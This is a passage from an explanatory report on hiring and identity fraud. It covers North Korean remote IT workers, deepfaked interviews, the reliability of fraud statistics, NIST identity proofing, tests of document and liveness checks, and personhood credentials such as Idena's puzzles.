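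ThaiCERT describes the scam as "believed to be linked to North Korean IT operatives", but doesn't say who believed it. The technology chief of iProov, which sells face checks, told IT Brew that it looked more like a low-effort attempt, and nobody has established what Kenta wanted.

Rebholz had studied deepfakes for years and still hesitated, because he feared rejecting a real person with a bad camera. Most interviewers would do worse. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, cites a review of research in which untrained people judged deepfakes correctly 55.5% of the time. If that accuracy applied equally to real and false faces, interviewers would accept real faces only 1.25 times as often as false ones, so a face that looked real would be very weak evidence that it was. If ten of 1,000 applicants used a false face, an interviewer with that accuracy would suspect five or six of them,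 along with about 440 honest applicants.

### North Korean IT workers

In the best-documented hiring fraud, North Korea sends IT workers abroad, or has them work from home, to take remote technical jobs under false names and pass their pay to the government. Fortune (2025) reports a United Nations estimate that this has brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, and a defector's account that each worker must earn $10,000 a month. At that rate, it would take about 2,100 to 5,000 workers to earn the UN's estimated totals, which fits reports of thousands. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, gives a newer estimate of $800 million a year.

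KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to resist online scams, hired an impostor in July 2024. Lundin reports that the man's face matched his application photo in four video interviews because he had altered the photo to look like himself. His background check came back clean because he was using the stolen identity of a real American. KnowBe4 contacted his references only by email. The company therefore checked him only against information that came from him or from the person whose identity he had stolen.

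KnowBe4 caught its fake employee only after sending him a laptop. He began loading malware as soon as he logged in, and the security team isolated the machine within 25 minutes. The company reported that he had taken no data. Someone who had just done the job might have lasted much longer. According to The Week's *Fake AI job seekers are flooding US companies*, some managers regretted losing fake employees because they did such good work.

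Employers post laptops to an address in the country where the worker claims to live, so the scheme also needs local helpers to keep the machines running in "laptop farms" that the workers control from abroad. Christina Chapman, who ran one from her home in Arizona between 2020 and 2023, was sentenced to eight and a half years in July 2025. Her farm served workers at 309 US companies, including Nike, and brought in more than $17 million in pay. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who rented out identities, was sentenced to five years in February 2026 for helping workers get jobs at about 40 companies.

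Lundin counts 479 companies in Justice Department cases. That is the sum of the 309 and the 40 plus 130 that the department said had been deceived when it announced searches of 29 laptop farms in 2025. Some companies may be counted more than once, since at least one of Didenko's laptops went to Chapman. The total also leaves out companies that never noticed or never reported anything.

Chapman had been running her laptop farm for about two years when ChatGPT was released, and her workers had passed interviews without it. North Korea used to train its workers for years, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic argues that AI has since removed that limit, because people who seem unable to write code or professional English can now get and keep engineering jobs with Claude's help.

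In the accounts Anthropic linked to the scheme, interview preparation, including mock interviews and drafted answers, made up 10% of activity. Writing software for websites made up 61%, general programming 26%, and server software 3%. About 80% of the use looked like the work of people who already had a job, which suggests the workers used models far more to keep jobs than to get through interviews. The simulated examples include requests to explain a piece of code, a smiley and a colleague's message about a picnic.

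The evidence about the interviews is less direct. Anthropic could see what people asked Claude, including during coding tests, but relied on public reporting for the claim that they held jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Its data would also be less likely to include skilled workers, who have less need to ask basic questions. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* lists the eleven governments that published a joint warning in July 2026. The warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), says that these workers often have high-level IT skills. Both accounts may be true if the scheme now uses experienced programmers as well as less capable ones who depend on a model.

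The alert also says that the workers increasingly use other people as proxies, who open accounts, sit job interviews and sometimes even meet the employer in person. This affects employers more than any model does, because a real local person will pass a deepfake detector and answer questions about the neighbourhood. An employer can catch the swap only by comparing the person it interviewed with the person doing the work.

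### What the fraud figures count

In a press release, Gartner (2025) predicted that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028, a forecast that has been widely repeated. Gartner sells research and advice to companies, including reports on candidate fraud. In a survey of 3,000 job candidates described in the same release, 6% admitted to having posed as somebody else in an interview or having had somebody pose for them.

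The 25% in the forecast is a share of profiles and the 6% in the survey is a share of people, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. If the 6% each submitted about five applications for every one from an honest candidate, a quarter of all applications would come from them. But many of those applications would carry real names, since a candidate who hires a stand-in still applies as himself. The survey probably missed organised fraudsters, who have no reason to fill in a questionnaire, and some people will have denied cheating. The survey therefore neither supports nor contradicts the forecast, and Gartner does not explain in the press release how it arrived at the 25%.

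The 6% also excludes people who only read a model's answers. In an earlier Gartner survey, 39% of 3,290 candidates said they had used AI when applying, and 29% of those, or about 11% of all the candidates surveyed, had used it to write answers to assessment questions.

Another commonly cited figure is that 17% of hiring managers have met a candidate using deepfake technology on video. Resume Genius (2025), which sells software for writing résumés, got this figure by surveying an online panel of 1,000 US hiring managers in January 2025. It counts managers who remember at least one case, so the share of candidates who use deepfakes may be tiny. If each manager had interviewed 50 people by video, one deepfake in about 270 candidates would produce this figure.

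Some of those managers may have mistaken a poor connection for a deepfake, and others will have missed convincing deepfakes. Among millennial managers, 24% reported a case, compared with 10% among Generation X. The younger managers may meet more fake applicants, recognise them more often or suspect people more readily.

Resume Genius repeated the question in June 2026 and again got 17%, although face-swapping software had improved. Resume Genius (2026) writes in the summary that managers had "caught" these candidates, but in the main text that they "reported encountering" them. It also gives the number of respondents as 1,500 in the text and 1,000 in the description of the method. Other surveys of people who hire found similar rates, such as 18% in one by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, and 15% in one by Software Finder. These results suggest that roughly one in six people who hire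 believe they have seen a deepfake, but none of the surveys checked whether they were right.

Fabric's software flagged 38.5% of 19,368 interviews on its platform between July 2025 and January 2026 for suspected cheating. An AI agent asked the questions, with no human interviewer to follow up. The figure is alarming but easy to misread, because the software flagged an interview when it put the probability of cheating above 40%. If its probabilities are accurate, some of the people it flagged were more likely to be honest than not.

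Vijayvergiya says the software detects 85% of cheating but doesn't give its false-positive rate. The table shows what the 38.5% would mean at four hypothetical false-positive rates.

| Honest candidates flagged | Candidates who really cheated | Honest people among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 0% |
| 10% | 38% | 16% |
| 20% | 28% | 37% |
| 30% | 15% | 66% |

Fabric concedes in *AI Interview Cheating Detection* that no vendor will quote a false-positive number, and it describes a flag as a probability rather than a verdict. It lists gaze tracking among the signals in its cheating report, but says in the questions and answers at the end that it does not rely on gaze detection. An employer would want to know which is true before rejecting anyone.

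The Interview Guys' *The State of Hiring Fraud 2026* (2026) repeats the number without these cautions. Its headline presents the number as the share of candidates who "are cheating", and the report calls a rise from 9% to 45% within three months a tripling, though it is a fivefold increase. New cheating tools may explain such a fast rise, but so could a change in Fabric's customers or detection software.

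Of the flagged candidates, 61% reached the pass mark, and Vijayvergiya reports that flagged candidates scored higher than the rest. If most of the flags are right, passing Fabric's interview had a likelihood ratio below 1 for honest work, meaning that candidates who had help were more likely to pass than those who did not.

Companies that sell assessments also have an interest in concluding that cheating is rare, because employers will stop buying tests they believe everyone cheats on. Alan Redman, chief science officer at the assessment company Clevry, told ace.media that most data he had seen suggested relatively little AI cheating. CodeSignal, which sells skills tests, reported that the flag rate on its supervised tests rose from 16% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* (2026). Neither statement establishes how many candidates cheat.

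### Meeting in person and other responses

Google and Cisco have brought back some in-person interviews, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Gartner (October 2025) reported that, to combat fraud, 74% of organisations were turning to in-person interviews and 81% to video interviews. It said these interviews "may help catch fraud, but won't prevent it".

An in-person interview is most effective against live answer assistance, because the interviewer can see the desk and choose the computer. It also stops a candidate from using a fake face on video. It is less effective against a stolen identity, since an impostor can bring a forged document, and a proxy can attend for somebody else. The governments' alert recommends in-person interviews even though it also describes proxies meeting employers. The advice still makes sense, because the fraudster then needs a convincing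 person who is willing to travel and risk arrest.

Cost limits how early in the process an employer can interview candidates in person. If a trip costs $500, bringing in three finalists adds $1,500 to the cost of a hire, which is small compared with a programmer's salary. Bringing in a hundred people for the first round would cost $50,000.

Work trials test skill for longer. Moczadło pays candidates to spend at least one full day in the office before he hires them. Colleagues can watch them ask questions, get stuck and change course, none of which shows in a finished answer. Finding a free day is hard for candidates who already have a job, though. ThaiCERT reports a similar suggestion that new employees spend their first week on site, which would also show whether the person who turned up is the one who interviewed.

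A reference call takes little effort, but the employer has to find the number itself. Daon, which sells identity checks, recommends going through a former employer's official channels instead of the contacts the applicant provides, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake candidates, AI resumes increasingly infiltrate hiring processes*. Even this may fail if the applicant is using a stolen identity, because the former manager will truthfully confirm that the named person worked there and did well. The employer needs to connect that record to the person in the video interview, for example by asking the manager to join for two minutes and say hello.

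Checking identity before making an offer costs the employer less than discovering a fraud afterwards. The FBI advises employers to withhold access to company systems until background checks are complete. KnowBe4 now sends laptops to a pickup shop that asks for photo identification. KnowBe4's founder thinks this would have prevented the 2024 case, although a helper with a forged licence might still collect the laptop.

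Large companies can also compare applications with one another and watch what happens after hiring. Amazon's security chief said the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants, using software and human reviewers to find inconsistencies in education histories and online profiles. In another case, Amazon noticed that keystrokes from a laptop in Arizona were arriving slightly late, which suggested that somebody abroad was controlling it. A small company receives too few applications to find patterns by comparing them.

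None of these employers has published what share of fraudsters a given check stopped or how many honest applicants it turned away. The evidence is mostly single cases, and companies are more likely to describe the fraudsters they caught.

### Honest applicants who look suspicious

In the Software Finder survey, nearly half of hiring professionals said they had rejected candidates because they suspected AI use, and half regarded an "AI-enhanced" résumé as a form of fraud. An applicant who used a model to correct her grammar could lose a job for either reason.

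Many warning signs also appear in honest people with a disability. Vijayvergiya tells interviewers to look for eyes that move in straight lines from left to right. A deaf applicant reading live captions does this, and answers after a delay because the captions arrive late. Someone with a memory problem who relies on notes makes the same eye movements. A person who stammers may turn the camera off to feel more at ease, or repeat a question to gain time.

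Foreign applicants face a similar problem. The governments' list of warning signs includes unnatural phrasing in a profile, as if it had been machine translated, and an offer to work for less than the market rate. Both are common among genuine freelancers in poorer countries. Under the alert, several signs together are grounds for suspicion, which is more sensible than rejecting an applicant over one, but an honest freelancer who also has a weak internet connection could show three.

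In-person rounds shift the burden onto applicants who cannot easily travel, such as wheelchair users, carers and people who would need a visa to attend. Gartner found that 62% of candidates were more likely to apply for a job that required an in-person interview, and presents this as reassurance for employers. The preference may well reflect candidates' own worries about fake jobs, since only half of those surveyed trusted that the jobs they applied for were legitimate. The 62% figure also doesn't show how many of the other candidates would be unable to attend.

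Employers can reduce these problems without giving up the checks. They can pay for travel, let an applicant go to the nearest office or a partner's office, and ask before the call whether anyone will be using captions or notes. Someone who has arranged to use captions can still take the hand test and answer follow-up questions. Giving a suspected applicant a second interview does much less harm than rejecting a good one, and in Pindrop's case the second interview produced the clearest evidence of fraud.

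Doing nothing harms honest applicants too. AARP, the American organisation for older people, points out that every fake applicant who gets an interview takes a place a real one could have had.

### Interviews that allow AI

Some employers no longer try to keep language models out of interviews. *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that technology companies are divided over whether to allow AI in coding interviews. Eva Chan, a career expert at Resume Genius, argues in CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) that employers who screen résumés with AI should let candidates use it too. The same article recommends live problem-solving, structured interviews and samples of real work.

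When an employer allows AI in an interview, the applicant claims that she can get good work out of the tools she will have in the job, not that she wrote every line of code herself. Reading out a model's answer is then not dishonest, and the employer doesn't need to watch her eyes for signs of it. Honest candidates also no longer lose out to those who break a ban on AI.

The problem has to be too hard for a model to solve alone, because otherwise skilled and unskilled applicants will both pass and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1, just as with secret help. An employer can give applicants a model's plausible but faulty solution and ask them to find the fault, or change a requirement halfway through and ask what has to be rewritten. Applicants who understand the work have an advantage on such tasks, at least until models can do them unaided.

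An employer that allows AI still has to find out who the applicant is. Some North Korean workers did satisfactory work with a model's help, but their employers had paid a sanctioned government and given impostors access to their systems. Those workers would also have passed an open-book coding test.

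## Identity documents, face checks and appearing in person

Employers, banks and agencies that stop using personal questions usually ask for an identity document and check the applicant's face instead, so a fraudster needs more than bought data.

### One applicant, three steps

NIST divides identity proofing into resolution, validation and verification. A hypothetical applicant, Ana Reyes, opens a benefits account on her phone while nobody at the agency watches. The agency has hired a company, the provider, to check who she is.

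In the resolution step, the provider works out which person she claims to be. She photographs her driving licence and gives her name, birth date, address and a government-issued number, such as the one on the licence. Together these should single out one person among everyone the agency serves.

Validation covers both the licence and the details on it. Software looks for signs of tampering, compares the printed text with the data in the barcode, and checks that a physical card is in front of the camera. The provider then compares Ana's details with an authoritative source, meaning the body that issued them or a service with direct access to its records. For a licence, this could be a service that looks up state motor vehicle records. The provider must also check that Ana is not recorded as dead.

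A thief holding Ana's real licence would also pass the checks so far. Verification tests whether the licence belongs to the person with the phone. Ana takes a selfie, and software scores how closely it resembles the portrait on the card. A liveness check tests whether the face belongs to a person who is present. Passive checks analyse the video without any action from her, while active checks require her to turn her head or smile.

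NIST also accepts methods that don't involve a face check, such as returning a code mailed to the address on record or reporting the amount of a tiny deposit in Ana's bank account. When the process is complete, the provider sends a notice to a validated address so that Ana can object if somebody else has enrolled as her.

### Three levels of assurance

NIST sets three identity assurance levels and grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. A mobile phone account can count as fair. Strong evidence, such as a driving licence, carries a photo and comes from an issuer under regular oversight. Superior evidence also carries the issuer's digital signature, as the chip in a passport does.

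| Level | Evidence | How the check takes place | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece, fair or better | Online or on site, with or without staff; face matching optional | Automated enrolment in bulk, synthetic identities, use of stolen personal details |
| 2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong, or one superior | As at level 1, with stricter proof that the evidence belongs to the applicant | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and basic social engineering |
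| 3 | As at level 2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | On site, with a trained agent | Also advanced forgery, theft and social engineering, and people who later deny having enrolled |

Social engineering means tricking or pressuring a person into helping the attacker. NIST's example is a victim who sends identity documents to someone posing as an employer. If the victim completes the whole process, the documents and face are genuine, so only an agent who notices distress or confusion is likely to stop the attack.

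Remote and on-site proofing differ mainly in who controls the equipment. Ana's check was remote and unattended, like the one high-risk applicants get through the federal aid form. On a video call, an agent attends, but the applicant still chooses the device and could feed it false pictures. NIST counts a kiosk as on-site even if the agent appears on its screen from another city, because the provider owns the camera. An agent in the same room can also feel the card, examine it under ultraviolet light, and look for putty or glue on a face.

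### Forged cards and false video

Generated documents are already on sale. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document forgery, describes a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them around the world. *IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the identity-check company Onfido, which found that an attacker can photograph a convincing fake card with a real phone. The photograph hasn't been edited, so software that looks only for edited images will pass it. The software has to spot faults in the card, such as a wrong font.

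A passport chip is much harder to fake than a passport page. A generator can draw a perfect page, but it can't produce the issuing government's digital signature on the chip's data, which requires a secret key. A provider that reads the chip therefore doesn't depend on forgery detectors keeping up with forgers, but it still has to establish that the passport belongs to the person holding it.

Fraudsters can fake a face in two ways. In a presentation attack, they hold something like a photo, screen or mask up to the camera. In an injection attack, they feed false video into the system in place of the camera's picture. Face-swapping programs can generate this video live from a single public photo on an ordinary gaming computer. NIST requires providers to look for signs of injection, such as a virtual camera (software that poses as a webcam), and warns that liveness checks are not enough to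 stop every such attack.

### What independent tests measured

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems in 2025 at a facility in Maryland. Seven took part in the document round, which used Maryland and California licences and fakes from the department's investigators. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted more fakes than the department allowed, and four rejected too many genuine cards. One rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so a card that passed was more likely to be fake than one that failed. Callers who passed the questions at Pindrop's call centre were likewise more likely to be fraudulent than those who failed.

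Academic tests of forgery detectors are no more encouraging. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) made realistic identity cards for imaginary countries and digitally altered some of them. When they set four leading detectors to reject about 10% of genuine cards, the detectors missed close to half of the altered ones. These were general image-forgery detectors, whereas a commercial system may combine several such tools with other checks.

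Face matching works much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers took part in that round. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten systems met all the department's minimum standards. Three others failed to match more than half of genuine people with their own documents. The median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim, and a fraudster can choose a similar victim.

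In the liveness round, only four of 18 systems kept successful attacks within the Department of Homeland Security's limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One active system stopped every attack but turned away about 6% of genuine people. In an earlier round, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, one system had an 88% error rate on attacks with screens and printouts, although the median was 2%.

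Those figures are probably a poor guide to performance against injected video, which falls outside the international standard for testing liveness. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 72 of them with a live face swap fed in through a virtual camera. The system prompted them to make random movements and ran a detector that had not been trained on output from the two face-swapping programs. It accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. With so few attacks, the true rate at which the system accepts them could be close to 10%.

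The movements improved detection overall. While the person sat still, the detector gave an attack a more suspicious score than a genuine session 88% of the time, and this rose to 99% when it averaged its scores over all the movements. The exception was covering part of the face with a hand, which made detection worse than sitting still against one program that the researchers had set up to handle hands. Job interviewers use the hand test too, and NIST suggests something similar for video calls, so an organisation that relies on it should test it against current software.

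The table gives the likelihood ratios that these figures imply.

| Check | Genuine accepted | Impostors or fakes accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document system that rejected fewest genuine cards | 99.4% | 13.8% | 7 |
| Document system that rejected most genuine cards | under 3% | over 10% | under 0.3 |
| General forgery detectors, altered cards | about 90% | about 50% | about 1.8 |
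| Best passive liveness system | over 99.5% | 1.7% | about 59 |
| An active liveness system, from Idemia | 95.2% | 3.3% | 29 |
| Random movements against live face swaps | 88.9% | 2.8% | 32 |
| Face matching, similar-looking impostors | over 99.3% | 0.02% | about 5,000 |

The last row comes from the vendor Shufti's own account of its results in the government test, where its system was one of the five best.

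A birth-city question had a ratio of 11 against a stranger with ten guesses, which is better than the first document system's ratio. But the IRS's questions had a ratio of only about 1 against thieves who had the answers, whereas the document tests already assume an impostor with a prepared fake. A ratio of 7 against such an impostor is a real but modest improvement.

### The weakest step

The ratio of 5,000 protects Ana only if an impostor shows his own face with her genuine licence. If he puts his portrait on a forged licence with her details, his face will match it as well as hers matches the genuine one, so only the document check can expose him. If he has her genuine licence and presents a false version of her face, her protection depends on the liveness check.

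Under NIST's limits, some of these routes are much easier for an impostor than others. Document software may reject at most 10% of genuine cards and accept at most 10% of fakes. Face matching may wrongly accept at most one impostor in 10,000 and wrongly reject at most one genuine person in 100. The liveness check must let through fewer than 7% of impostors' attacks. A system that just meets these limits has a likelihood ratio of about 9,900 against a thief showing his own face with a stolen card, 14 against a false face and 9 against a forged card. The figure of 14 assumes that the liveness check never rejects an honest person. Fraudsters will choose the forged card, so improving face matching further would achieve little.

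Checking a document's details with the issuer catches forgeries that use an invented name or licence number. A forger who uses stolen details still passes, unless the provider compares the applicant's face with the portrait the issuer has on file, which the forger cannot change. NIST allows providers to use that portrait instead of the one on the card.

A provider can also check for duplicate enrollments by searching for a new applicant's face among those of everybody already enrolled. NIST allows one false match per 1,000 such searches, so an agency enrolling a million people could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. A person must review each match before the provider refuses anyone, since some matches will be twins.

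### People the checks turn away

An honest person with a valid licence can fail because of a worn card or an old phone. A system that only just meets NIST's limits could turn away about 109 of every 1,000 genuine applicants, nearly all at the document step. NIST also advises providers not to tell applicants which detail was wrong, since a fraudster could use the answer to correct stolen data. This means an honest applicant whose name is misspelt in a state database isn't told what went wrong either.

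Some applicants have no identity documents to photograph. NIST's list of people who may need another route includes those who are homeless, have lost their homes in a disaster, or have no bank account. NIST recommends two kinds of human help. A trusted referee works for the provider, the agency or a third party, and is trained to judge unusual cases. A referee can accept a marriage certificate that explains why a woman's licence and tax records show different names. An applicant reference represents the applicant. A shelter worker might vouch for a man whose papers burned in a fire, after proving her own identity to at least the level required of him.

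Both routes let somebody in on another person's word, so a bribed or deceived helper could admit an impostor. NIST requires providers to record who vouched and to tell that person the legal consequences. A helper who vouches for fifty strangers will stand out in those records, which makes vouching hard to exploit in bulk. For adults, NIST recommends these services but doesn't require them, so a provider can omit them, though it must allow references for children under 18.

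Error rates also differ between groups. Paravision, which sells passive systems, says the department reported more errors among older users on some active liveness checks. NIST allows a face matcher's error rate for any group to be at most 25% higher than the overall rate. If 0.6% of genuine people fail overall, the limit for each group is 0.75%.

That rule is hard to test. Xie and colleagues describe a fairness study of remote identity checks for which the US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people from five racial and ethnic groups. With about 800 people in each group, a system that wrongly rejects 0.6% of people would reject about five per group, and one that wrongly rejects 0.75% would reject six. Reliably telling the two systems apart would take roughly 20,000 people per group. A study of 4,000 people can detect a large gap between groups but is too small to show that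 a system meets the rule.

### Stored faces

Providers that collect faces and documents create a new target for thieves. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management said that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its records. People can't change their fingerprints or face after a leak, just as they can't change their mother's maiden name. NIST requires providers to get consent, encrypt the data and publish how long they keep it, but at level 3 it also requires them to keep a biometric sample.

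A leaked face does less damage than a leaked maiden name if the liveness check works, because the thief has to present the face, not just know what it looks like. Most people's faces are online anyway. A stolen file that pairs a clear selfie with a scan of the same person's licence is more dangerous, because a thief can use it both to forge a card and to fake the face. A provider that deletes the images after the check and keeps only the result would expose much less in a breach.

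### Passkeys and recovery codes

Once Ana has an account, the agency needs to recognise her without repeating all this. It can use a passkey, which is a secret key that her phone creates for one website. The website stores a matching public key, which can check the phone's replies but can't produce them. When she signs in, the website sends a random number, she unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the number. It does this only for the website's real address, so a fake sign-in page can't get a usable signature. Signing in this way doesn't rely on answers that Ana could forget or give away in a conversation.

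Some passkeys stay on one device, and others synchronise across the owner's devices through an online account. NIST (2025) added synchronised passkeys to its guidelines in July 2025. They are more convenient, but somebody who takes over the online account may be able to get the keys.

A customer who loses her only device faces the problem that security questions were supposed to solve. NIST recognises four general ways to recover an account:

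- **A saved code.** The provider issues a random code of at least 64 bits, and she keeps it on paper. It works like the random answer to a security question, and she can lose it in the same way.
- **A code sent to her.** The provider sends at least six random digits to a phone, email or postal address.
- **A recovery contact.** The provider sends the code to a friend she has chosen. A fraudster could try to get it from the friend, perhaps by imitating her voice.
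- **Repeated proofing.** She shows her document and face again, which exposes the account to the same forgeries as before.

Codes sent to a phone are hard to guess. *NIST & Compliance*, a page from the identity software company Avatier, says NIST caps consecutive wrong guesses at 100, which gives a guesser about one chance in 10,000. Over 80% of Google's users could enter a code sent by text, so the likelihood ratio against a guesser is about 8,000. Fraudsters mostly get the code in other ways, such as persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to their own SIM card, or putting up a fake page that passes the code on as the victim types it. At the financial organisation Pindrop studied, 22% of fraudsters passed a code check. Combined with Google's 80%, that gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 4.

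Avatier also notes that NIST bars sending login codes by email and restricts text messages. NIST still allows both for account recovery, so a passkey protects an account only as well as the recovery route behind it. The provider must also notify the customer of the recovery, but the notice helps only if it reaches her before an intruder does any damage. IDPro, an association for people who work in digital identity, describes recovering a bank account by showing a licence at a branch. Fraud is possible there too, but it is much harder to commit at scale than online.

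### Verified people with borrowed answers

None of these checks shows whose words an applicant is using. A student passes them as easily with a model-written essay as with her own, so passing, even at level 3, is no evidence of who wrote the essay (a likelihood ratio of 1). The same is true of a job applicant who reads out a model's answers.

Supervised tests and in-person interviews limit AI help even when the college doesn't know who the candidates are. It would need to check passports only to know whose work it was marking.

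## Credentials that prove someone is a person

A survey company needs to know that each answer comes from a person and that nobody answers twice. If it asks every respondent for a passport, it also collects names, birth dates and faces that it has to guard. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. Adler and colleagues think they are now urgent because AI can imitate people online, though it can't turn up in person or break good cryptography. The assumption about cryptography needs closer watching than it did in 2024. AI systems now do research-level mathematics, so issuers should be able to replace their algorithms.

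### One person, two websites

An issuer, such as a government or a charity, checks that somebody is a real person and gives them a credential that works at many websites. Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

- **A limit per person.** The issuer gives each person at most one credential and checks for duplicates when people enrol. Credentials also expire, or holders regularly prove that they still have their own.
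- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** Each website knows the holder by a different code. Nobody can connect the codes, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

Suppose Ana Reyes, the benefits applicant, gets a credential from her state and uses it at a survey site and on a dating app. Her phone picks a secret number and keeps it. The phone calculates a public key from that number, and the state adds the key to a list of valid keys. The state marks her licence number as used so she can't enrol twice, but it doesn't need to record which key is hers.

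In a toy version, Ana's secret is 5. The state, the survey site and the dating app each have their own public number. For each one, her phone raises the number to the power of 5, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder.

| Where | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 23 |
|---|---|---|
| The state's list of keys | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 12 |
| Survey site | 2⁵ = 32 | 9 |
| Dating app | 3⁵ = 243 | 13 |

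Ana's number on the survey site is 9. If she tries to sign up again, her phone produces 9 again, so the site can detect the repeat. Her number on the dating app is 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find her secret by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers so large that this would take far too long.

Ana also has to show that she didn't make up the code 9. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, her phone proves that it knows the secret behind the 9:

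1. The phone picks a random number, say 6, and sends the remainder of 2⁶, which is 18.
2. The site asks at random for either the random number or the sum of the random number and the secret.
3. If the site asks for the random number, the phone sends 6, and the site checks that 2⁶ gives 18. If it asks for the sum, the phone sends 11, and the site checks that 2¹¹ gives the same remainder as 18 × 9. Both give 1.

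The check on the sum works because 2⁶ × 2⁵ = 2¹¹. Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for either request but not both, so they fail half the time. Their chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random number, is about one in a million. The site never learns the secret, because in each round it sees only the random number or its sum with the secret.

The full proof must also show that the same secret belongs to some key on the state's list, without revealing which one. This takes more mathematics but can use the same kind of random challenge. The survey site can then confirm that the person signing up is on the list and has not signed up before.

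If Ana loses her phone and the state kept no record of which key was hers, it can't cancel the key. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or even security questions whose answers don't identify the holder. Short expiry dates also help, because a lost credential soon stops working.

Replacing credentials too readily can let people evade bans. A new secret gives its owner new codes at every site, so a man banned from the dating app could report a lost phone and rejoin as a new user. Theft can also compromise the holder's anonymity. In a system like the toy version, a thief who copied Ana's secret could calculate her code at any site and find her accounts in a leaked list.

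### Ways to enforce the limit

An issuer has to find out whether an applicant already has a credential. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Method | What stops a second credential | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The issuer records each document number it has used | Forged documents |
| Iris scans (World) | The issuer compares new irises with those already enrolled | Sensitive data, and special equipment |
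| Social vouching (BrightID, Proof of Humanity) | Existing members vouch for newcomers, or software analyses who knows whom | People with several separate circles of friends |
| Simultaneous tests (Idena) | Everybody takes the test at the same moment | Software that can take many tests at once |

A charity could issue credentials based on passports without help from the government that issued the passports. If it accepted photographs of driving licences, a forger with fifty fake cards could get fifty credentials. Checking the digital signature on a passport's chip avoids this.

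Searching for duplicates among millions of people requires a very precise measurement. If a matcher wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 10,000, the limit NIST sets for face matching, a newcomer to a system with 18 million members would match about 1,800 of them. Irises are attractive for this purpose because they are much more distinctive than faces. Still, World expects that its scanner "may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors", according to its white paper, quoted in *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024).

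Vouching is better at showing that a person exists than that they have enrolled only once. Someone could get one credential through colleagues and another through a climbing club. Events called pseudonym parties avoid this problem by having everyone attend at the same time, closing the doors, and giving each person one token as they leave.

### Idena's puzzles

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, holds the simultaneous gathering online. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain. Every one to three weeks, all Idena members log in at the same time and get two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle shows the same four pictures in two different orders, and the member picks the order that tells a story, such as flour, dough, a frying pan and pancakes. Ohlhaver and colleagues think a few unusually quick people can keep up two accounts, and very rarely three, but their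 evidence is only anecdotal.

AI scores have moved closer to human scores. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) reported in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that AI teams solved 60% to 76% of the puzzles, while people solved 95%. In *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025) collected 11,674 puzzles and tested models that mostly worked from written descriptions of the pictures. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 77.9%, and fifteen models voting together solved 85.2%. People solved 95.3%.

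Idena gives "verified" status to members who solve at least 75% of their puzzles, and "human" status to those who solve at least 92% of 24 or more. The table shows how often each would reach those thresholds after exactly 24 puzzles, assuming the puzzles are equally hard and independent.

| Who answers | Correct answers per puzzle | Reach 75% | Reach 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.3% | nearly 100% | 69% |
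| Fifteen models voting | 85.2% | 95% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9% | 73% | 2% |

"Verified" status has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 against the fifteen models, so it is almost worthless as evidence that a member is human. "Human" status has a ratio of about 6, though nearly a third of honest people would fail to get it at that point. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 can probably solve the puzzles about as well as people, which would bring both ratios close to 1.

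Good models also remove the limit that tests place on how many accounts one person can open, because software can take thousands of tests in the two minutes a person needs for one.

### Rented people

Idena paid members in its own currency, worth $2 to $14 for half an hour's work every one to three weeks. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, operators they call "puppeteers" recruited people to pass Idena's tests and hand over the keys to their accounts, sometimes for a share of the money. The paper reports that bots did not create fake accounts between Idena's launch and May 2022, but by then 23 operators, fewer than 0.6% of the independent participants, controlled at least about 40% of accounts and almost half of the rewards. Idena then abandoned the principle of equal rewards.

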